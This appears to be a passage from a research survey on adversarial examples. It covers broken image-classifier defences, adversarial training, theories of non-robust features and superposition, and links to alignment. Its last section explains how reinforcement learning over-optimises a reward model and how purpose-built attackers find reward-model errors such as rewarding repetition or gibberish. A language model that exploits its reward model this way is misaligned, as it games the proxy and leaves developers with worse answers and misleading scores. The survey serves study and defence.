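Defences still failed after many designers began testing them with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences had such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all thirteen. They reported every defence they had picked, so they did not leave out any that held up.

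One of the thirteen defenses hides the gradient on purpose. After each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps, and its slope at one point doesn't help predict the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points near each image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from the 50.0% its designers had reported to 0.16%.

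Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the network's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks do produce unusual scores, but an attacker can use other methods. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores stayed stable under noise and matched those of an ordinary photograph with a different label, and the detector caught none of them.

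A third defense used random sampling to classify images, so its output varied slightly each time. It had a 5 to 10% chance of misclassifying an unaltered test image on each attempt, and an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it made a mistake.

Breaking the thirteen defences required no new methods. Tramèr and colleagues thought the problem was how people used the attacks, since designers often tested a defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. The researchers contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

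Adversarial examples were hard to remove partly because an attacker only has to find one method that works, while the designer of a defence has to show that none does. A designer who has spent months on a defence is also poorly suited to attacking it.

Still, the re-evaluations cover a small part of the literature. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues filtered ten years of papers from the preprint server arXiv and found 1,652 that might propose a defence. They chose 211 varied papers with public code and could get the code running for only 46, after a few hours' work on each. Nobody knows how the rest would hold up if re-evaluated. Researchers also rarely publish an attack on a single defence, because the field no longer considers that a contribution.

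Testing defences may come to take less human work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In the 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the current figures are probably higher.

### What held up, and what it cost

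Mądry's adversarial training worked better than rival defenses, partly because Mądry and colleagues had studied the attack before relying on it. Training on the worst perturbation works only if the program can find something close to it. They ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and none had a much higher one. They conjectured that any other attack using only the gradient would do no better, so a network that resisted this one would resist the rest. They also found that resisting the attack required a much larger network than classifying ordinary images did.

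Their best networks correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 89% of MNIST images under the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Under black-box attacks, the figures were more than 64% and 95%. They published the networks and invited people to attack them. A year later, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% on CIFAR-10, which supports the conjecture, at least for that budget. They cautioned that training on max-norm perturbations gives limited protection against other kinds of change, and that the method had proved difficult to use on ImageNet.

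A certified defence goes further, because it comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer for a given image. For a linear classifier, such as the panda classifier, the proof takes one line. Changing each input by at most ε can move the score by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

so any image whose score is further from zero than this will keep its label. With 10,000 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.004, the score can move by at most 4, and an image with a score of −5 is safe.

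Nobody knows an efficient way to compute exactly how much a small change to the input can change a deep network's output, so designers calculate an upper limit instead. They do this by multiplying together a limit for each layer, which compounds the overestimates. Szegedy's limits for AlexNet multiplied to almost 800,000, far too loose to certify anything. To get useful proofs, designers have to train the network in a way that keeps the limits small, and this usually lowers ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training does. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study. An attack can't overturn a correct proof, but the proof covers only the kind and size of change it was written for.

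Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every network with the same strong combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ranking classified 75.28% of test images correctly under attack at the 8/255 budget, and 93.6% when the images were unaltered. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on unaltered images, so the most robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

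On average, the 98 CIFAR-10 models were 12.0 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, although Bunzel had to use a similar design instead of the same one for more than half of the models. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the averages were 67% on ordinary images and 32% under attack. On ImageNet, where the ranking allows half the attack budget, they were 73% and 47%.

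### Small perturbations in untrained networks

Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples before any training, so flaws in training, such as rewarding the wrong features, may not be the only cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with weights chosen at random. With a probability of at least 95%, a single step along the gradient changes the network's answer. For a typical input x made of d numbers, the size of the step is proportional to ‖x‖₂/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55, so the change would be a few hundredths of the image's length ‖x‖₂, depending on a constant that the proof leaves open.

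The network in the proof gives a single number, and its sign is the answer. The argument has three parts:

- The output is small. With high probability, it is at most some constant a away from zero.
- The gradient is not small. Its length at x is at least some constant C.
- The gradient hardly changes nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3 everywhere in that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since the output started at a distance of at most a from zero, its sign must flip.

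The third part, that the network behaves almost like a linear function close to the input, resembles Goodfellow's linear explanation from 2014. Daniely and Mehalel call this distance essentially the smallest possible for a result of this kind, because changing the answer of even a random linear classifier almost always takes a perturbation of at least about that size. Earlier theorems had covered networks without convolutions, and a 2025 theorem had covered convolutional networks, but with larger perturbations and no method for finding them.

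The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers that don't widen much and a smooth version of the units in common use. More importantly, it covers networks with random weights, not trained ones, and adversarial training removes many of the errors. The result suggests that networks become robust only if training makes them so, and that there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to do this.

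### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in all three re-evaluations, described this history to alignment researchers at a workshop in Vienna on 21 July 2024 (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). In his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he called himself "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". He said people had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on telling a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old could do. The number is plausible, since the literature search for *AutoAdvExBench* found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples.

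Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers' own attack was supposed to lower accuracy, but when Carlini ran it on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. Neither the designers nor the reviewers had acted on this problem. Carlini reasoned that if changing the images in one direction made the network more accurate, changing them in the opposite direction should make it less so. He changed one character in the code so that the attack minimised the quantity it had been maximising, and accuracy fell to 5%.

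Carlini acknowledged that one bad paper doesn't condemn a field, so he also showed the best results. In 2020, a plot of the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time looked like a straight line, which made him hopeful. Extending that line would have put the record at about 90% by 2024, but progress levelled off. Whether this progress was "limited" is a matter of judgement. The best networks' robust accuracy rose from 46% to 75% in about seven years, which more than halved their errors under attack, but a person makes almost none of these mistakes.

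Carlini thought that alignment researchers had a harder task. Anyone can check whether a classifier gave the original label, but there is no formula for checking whether a language model has explained how to build a bomb. He could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. He advised them to choose problems where solving adversarial examples is not part of the task, "because if it is, you're going to lose". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made much the same argument the following February, but Carlini was a co-author, so it isn't independent support.

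### Did the small-perturbation game matter?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most work on defences dealt with "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. If the problem is artificial, slow progress on it is less alarming. Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to define the problem four years earlier.

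Gilmer and colleagues asked what a real attacker can do. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything at all. In each case, the attacker has far more freedom than in attacks limited to small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

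They also criticized the most popular example, a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs less well "does not seem obviously desirable". Bunzel's figures strengthen this objection, because adversarially trained networks usually do lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

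They also argued that the usual norms poorly measure what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under those norms.

The criticism has held up well as a point about security. In undated notes, Vaudano quotes a slide from a later lecture by Carlini: despite several thousand papers, "there are basically no attacks". Carlini also said in the lecture that GPT-4 would be the same if the field had never existed, although he thought real attacks were now becoming a concern.

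Gilmer and colleagues limited their argument to papers that gave security as their motivation, and they accepted that there were other motivations. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) separates three possible aims: robustness in general, in the worst case, and against practical attacks. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to the third. In the Vienna talk, Carlini agreed that nobody would ever attack a system by getting a cat classified as guacamole. He used an imagined attacker to estimate the worst case, and on this view failing even against a restricted attacker is a bad sign.

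That reply justifies taking failure in the game seriously, but success would mean much less, because the game excludes most of what a real attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues came close to the concerns of safety researchers when they described adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, which Russell and colleagues had already used to describe AI systems that manipulate their own reward signal.

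A post on the forum LessWrong, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, argues that the image problem is a small version of the alignment problem. In both, people try to teach a machine a judgement they can make but can't write down. The machine's answers match theirs very well on average, and the disagreements are almost impossible to find by chance.

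## Do adversarial examples show that a network has learned the wrong concept?

A network can label every image in a test set as people would and still have learned a different rule. This is the main link between adversarial examples and alignment, because anyone who teaches a machine human values from examples can also check it on only a finite number of cases.

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right rule exactly. They took points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After a million training points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. With the coordinates suitably rotated, their network computes

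α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ²

and answers "outer" if the total is more than 1. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right everywhere only if every α lies between about 0.59 and 1. Most of them did not. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so its total depends on the average α, which was within the range. But a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along a coordinate with α = 1.2 gets a total of 1.2, and the network puts it on the outer sphere.

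No formula defines which photographs show a pig, so researchers have to use a network's mistakes to infer what it has learned. Better training should remove adversarial examples if they come from flaws in the fit, but they will survive ordinary improvements if they come from real patterns that people can't see. The linear explanation doesn't settle which of these is true, because it explains how small changes add up but not which patterns the weights respond to.

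### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were doing their job. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change η that the budget allows:

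E[ min over η of y · f(x + η) ] > 0.

Suppose furriness has a usefulness of 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Its worst-case value is 0.4, so it is robust. A faint texture may also have a usefulness of 0.5, but if the attacker can shift it by 0.8, its worst-case value is −0.3 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour furriness over an equally predictive texture.

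To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a new label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next label in the list. Under that rule every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
3. Change the image slightly, by at most 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, so that the network gives it the new label.
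4. Store the changed image with the new label. To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. Train a second network from scratch on this set, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The table shows the second network's accuracy, in percent, for CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
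|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because every image in that training set looks mislabelled to a person. A network that had learned from the visible content would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The second network could only have learned to recognise real frogs from the changes that made the first network classify images as frogs, so those changes must contain something that is also present in images of real frogs.

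Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove such patterns from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both, then gave the altered photograph the training image's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some robustness. When they made the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The robustness gained from the first set of pictures is much weaker against larger perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) with the usual max-norm limit of 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the cleaned-up images still contained non-robust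 features.

This account also explains transfer, since two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up many of the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### What the objections changed

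In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Chris Olah, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", organised the discussion. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code.

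Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of features that people can see. He tested this with a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. Trained on the images with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so visible features explain part of that result. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so visible features explain a larger share than he suggested. Trained on the images relabelled by the fixed rule, his classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain the most striking row of the table.

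Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. He looked for changes that would fool one network while leaving ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, with the right answer. He thus minimised

L(f, x + η, t) + the average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x + η, y),

where f is the network under attack, t the wrong label, y the right one and fᵢ one of the ten. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, this attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the target 99.6% of the time and a new network 52.1%.

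He then repeated the relabelling experiment. With ordinary adversarial examples, the second network classified 23.7% of the clean test images correctly. With the new kind, it classified only 2.5% correctly. It gave 75.9% of the images the next label in the list, which is what someone would learn from the visible content alone.

Nakkiran also made a task with no subtle patterns to find. Each image was all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple linear rule would resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the cause here was overfitting.

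In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from flaws in a model and said they had never meant to rule this out. They still argued that removing the flaws won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because standard attacks also change features that do predict the label, and the discussion did not refute this narrower claim.

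Eric Wallace's comment makes it harder to say what those features are. He trained networks on training images that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong labels, and they too did well on correctly labeled test data. A wrong label from a model that has learned the task still contains information about the task. Ilyas's group considered this another example of their point, that features were being transferred from one model to another.

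Later critics doubted that the features are so alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network has a human concept but relies too heavily on one detail of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether non-robust features are useful for more than predicting labels. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

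Crawford and colleagues measured whether an attack exploits a quirk of one network or a feature that other networks share. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after an attack on the original network. They then divided the change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A result near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of the original network, and a result near 1 means that the copies' output changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes. For small perturbations, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited quirks. For larger ones, most attacks changed features that the copies shared. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and tinting restored the correct answer for about 86% of the adversarial images built not to transfer to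 other networks, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label.

Adversarial training protected networks from the quirks, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed pixel changes of up to about 32/255 to alter the shared features enough to fool them. A designer can therefore expect to catch quirks by comparing one model with several others, but this check will miss a pattern that all the models learned from the same data. Such shared errors are more worrying for alignment.

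### Concepts that interfere with each other

A network might also have the right concepts and store them in a way that lets them disturb one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied how networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer with 80 neurons has room for only 80 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 400 features, their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The layer's reading for feature j is then

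aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i,

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference.

On ordinary images, most features are absent and the interference stays small. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. If a photograph contains three of them at full strength, they add at most 0.3 to the "dog" reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4. An attacker who instead raises all 400 by 0.02 adds 0.8, because many small changes add up, as they did with the pixels in the panda example.

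*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether networks are vulnerable because they store features on top of one another, which is called superposition. A toy network had to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the network stored on top of one another, and the easier it was to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis also looked for this reduction in ResNet18, a standard image network, although only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into a larger set of features with few active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from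 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so they could not say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted what the attacks should look like. Their small network adds up the evidence for each class and has to pass it through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ is the direction that the network reads for class j, the best way to turn a j into a k is

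η ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Each input changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two classes, even if that input is unrelated to either class. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found matched this formula with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

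The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the training data had no correlations between inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement, 98% did.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten labels, to two numbers. The overlaps between classes then predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79. The researchers claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial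 examples, not that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that these experiments measure correlations with the final layer's directions and do not recover the features in earlier layers.

Superposition and invisible patterns may both contribute to adversarial examples. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for the non-robust features in Ilyas's account. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, which left fewer features to overlap. However, the weak signals were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm them. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that real networks work this way.

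The accounts have different implications for alignment. If a network relies on patterns people can't see, the training data rewarded the wrong thing, and the designers need to change what they reward. If its concepts interfere, the data may have taught the right concepts, but the network packs too many of them into too little space. Gorton and Lewis point out that the remedy would then have an unavoidable drawback, because this packing, called superposition, lets a small network do the work of a much larger one.

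### Do people make the same mistakes?

Goodfellow argued in 2015 that adversarial images don't work on people as optical illusions. A 2018 paper by Elsayed, Goodfellow and others found that they do have a slight effect when people see them for less than a tenth of a second. The images, chosen because they fooled many networks at once, made people's answers less accurate.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture with no time limit. They asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither version showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255. The researchers thought the most likely cause was statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks respond to, rather than the details of how the networks are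 built. This supports Ilyas's view that the patterns are real, and it weakens the claim that people can't see them at all. But the effect on people was only a slight bias in a forced choice, much weaker than a network's error in classifying a pig as an airliner.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. They changed 224 × 224 pixel images by up to 30 in Euclidean norm, where two different ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. Changes that made these networks switch categories often made people switch too, after viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The study shows that adversarial training moves a network's categories closer to people's. It doesn't show that people share ordinary networks' errors, because these perturbations are far larger than the classic ones.

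Larger vision models also rely more on shape, as people do. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people identify it by shape 96% of the time. A Google model with 22 billion weights, announced in 2023, did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier model. It was also trained on an enormous collection of images, so size may not be the only cause. Its mistakes are more like people's, but that doesn't make it hard to attack.

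### From pictures to values

Alignment researchers were already arguing about this in 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano was over how easy it would be to make machine learning robust. A 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong revisited the dispute in light of the newer experiments.

The essay starts from an older fear that designers would leave one thing out of a machine's values. A powerful agent that valued pleasant experiences but had nothing like boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single experience. The success of generative models makes such an omission less likely, since image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces. But a learned concept of goodness could still be right about nearly every case people would normally show it and wrong about the strange cases that a powerful search finds.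 On this argument, the future depends partly on whether training can correct such errors in what networks learn.

The essay is cautiously hopeful, based on the study by Gaziv and colleagues and on Mądry's adversarially trained digit network. When attacks were allowed to make changes large enough to fool that network, they altered digits in ways that make sense to a person, such as rubbing out some of a 9's loop so that it reads as a 7 or a 4. Both are good examples of a learned category moving towards the human one, but they cover only changes that stay near a real photograph or digit, and the essay acknowledges that other types of attack still fooled the digit network.

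The LessWrong post that treats image robustness as a small version of the alignment problem expresses less hope about adversarial training, which it describes as patching errors one at a time in a space too large to cover. It also claims that no tiny change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket. The human studies are consistent with that claim but can't confirm it. The post recommends solving image robustness as a step toward solving alignment.

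One reply is that a classifier only does perception, in a single pass, so it is a poor model of how a mind would hold values. When people meet something unfamiliar, they look again, talk it over and run tests, and much of their ability to cope with new situations comes from this rather than from their eyesight. Elsayed's results fit this reply, since the images fooled people who had no time to look twice. The reply is a good reason not to infer bad values from a misclassified pig, but a weaker reason to be confident in a machine's values, because the machine would also use learned networks to reflect, and a second look helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

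Another reply is that some categories have no neat boundary to learn. Whether a business plan will be profitable can depend on tiny details, so no method could judge every plan correctly if an adversary chose them. Defenders of the argument answered that a boundary can exist without being smooth, and that a method can still be at fault for missing it. Human values may depend on small details in a similar way, more than a category such as "pig" does.

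The human studies also raise a problem for using human corrections to fix a machine's values. If small changes to a picture can sway people's judgements, carefully chosen changes to a plan or an argument might too, and their corrections would then teach the machine their mistakes.

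## Is training against a reward model an attack on it?

A reward model is a network that learns to predict human judgements. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request, and the network learns to give the better one a higher score. If R is the score, x the request, y₁ the answer people preferred and y₂ the other answer, training lowers

−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁. A gap of 2 means 88%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Amodei and colleagues in 2016, and Goodfellow in 2017, warned that this second stage would find the reward model's errors, as an attacker would.

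### Two searches and their limits

An attack on an image classifier raises the loss while keeping the change to the image within the budget ε. The program that trains a policy looks for

max over π of E[ R(x, y) ] − c · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, y an answer it writes to request x, and π₀ the policy as it was before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

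KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], averaged over answers that π writes.

If a policy used to write a certain kind of answer one time in 1,000, and training makes it write only that kind, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The coefficient c sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so the KL term plays roughly the same role as the perturbation budget. Training can produce wrong answers without anyone intending them.

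A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus some error. Training a policy is meant to raise the quality, but it can also raise the error. An attack on an image classifier gains only from error, because a picture of a pig is still a picture of a pig after a tiny change. Whether training behaves like an attack therefore depends on how much of the gain comes from error.

### Measuring over-optimisation

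Measuring quality takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from most of these labels and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then raised the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. This was the first careful measurement of overoptimization, an effect that researchers had often noticed.

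They raised the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This moves the policy a distance of log n − (n − 1)/n in KL divergence, although none of its weights change. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

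best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it again. Both values depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score at d = 2 is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5 with 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than the untrained policy's. In general, the curve peaks at α/2β and returns to zero at α/β. These values keep the arithmetic simple, but a real curve might peak earlier, since reaching d = 5 would take the best of about 200 billion answers. With β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes the best of about 150.

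The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak score is 1.36 at d = 2.7, and the score falls back to zero at d = 7.4. The curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubted that the formula holds for very small d.

They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more. In this experiment, the KL penalty mostly determined where on the curve the policy stopped. It brought no measurable benefit over stopping early, though they thought this result might depend on their settings.

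### Why quality falls

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers by score then brings an average gain in quality of

(gain in score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise vary equally, half of each gain in the score comes from noise and half from quality, so quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score.

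Quality falls only if the reward model's error grows as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues suggested that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. This part of the error resembles adversarial examples, because the network is right about typical inputs and wrong about those found by searching for high scores.

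Gao and colleagues presented their work mainly as a study of Goodhart's law. They called adversarial attacks and robustness "very closely related fields" and cited Szegedy's 2013 paper, but only in a short paragraph on related work.

An image classifier usually stays fixed while someone attacks it, but a developer can replace the reward model during training. By Gao's formula, training a new reward model on fresh judgements at each of k stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.5, d = 2.7 and four stages, that is about 1.9, more than the gain at the peak of the single-stage curve. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

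### Attacking reward models on purpose

Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that an opponent should hunt for situations that a reward model overrates, but they didn't build one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do this job. It earned a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored above the average ordinary answer while a second reward model scored them very low:

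R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the threshold.

R₁ is the target model, R₂ is the second model, and λ was around 10. The second model is used in place of a human judge, so the method misses any error that both models share.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges compared each adversarial answer with an ordinary one and confirmed that the reward models had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly from one model and not at all between the other two, both from Nvidia. Attacks on image models usually transfer better.

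They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as the better one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The best quality they reached in the synthetic tests was only slightly higher, so the gain was mostly in stability. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

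Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the repaired reward model scored 84.0% on a standard test of ordinary comparisons, against 83.3% without the repair. The evidence that it is robust is weaker, because Bukharin and colleagues tested it with the same kind of attack they had trained on, and many image defences passed such tests before failing against an adaptive attack. *ARES* (2026) likewise retrains a reward model on failures found by red teaming, then checks that the system hasn't begun to refuse harmless requests.

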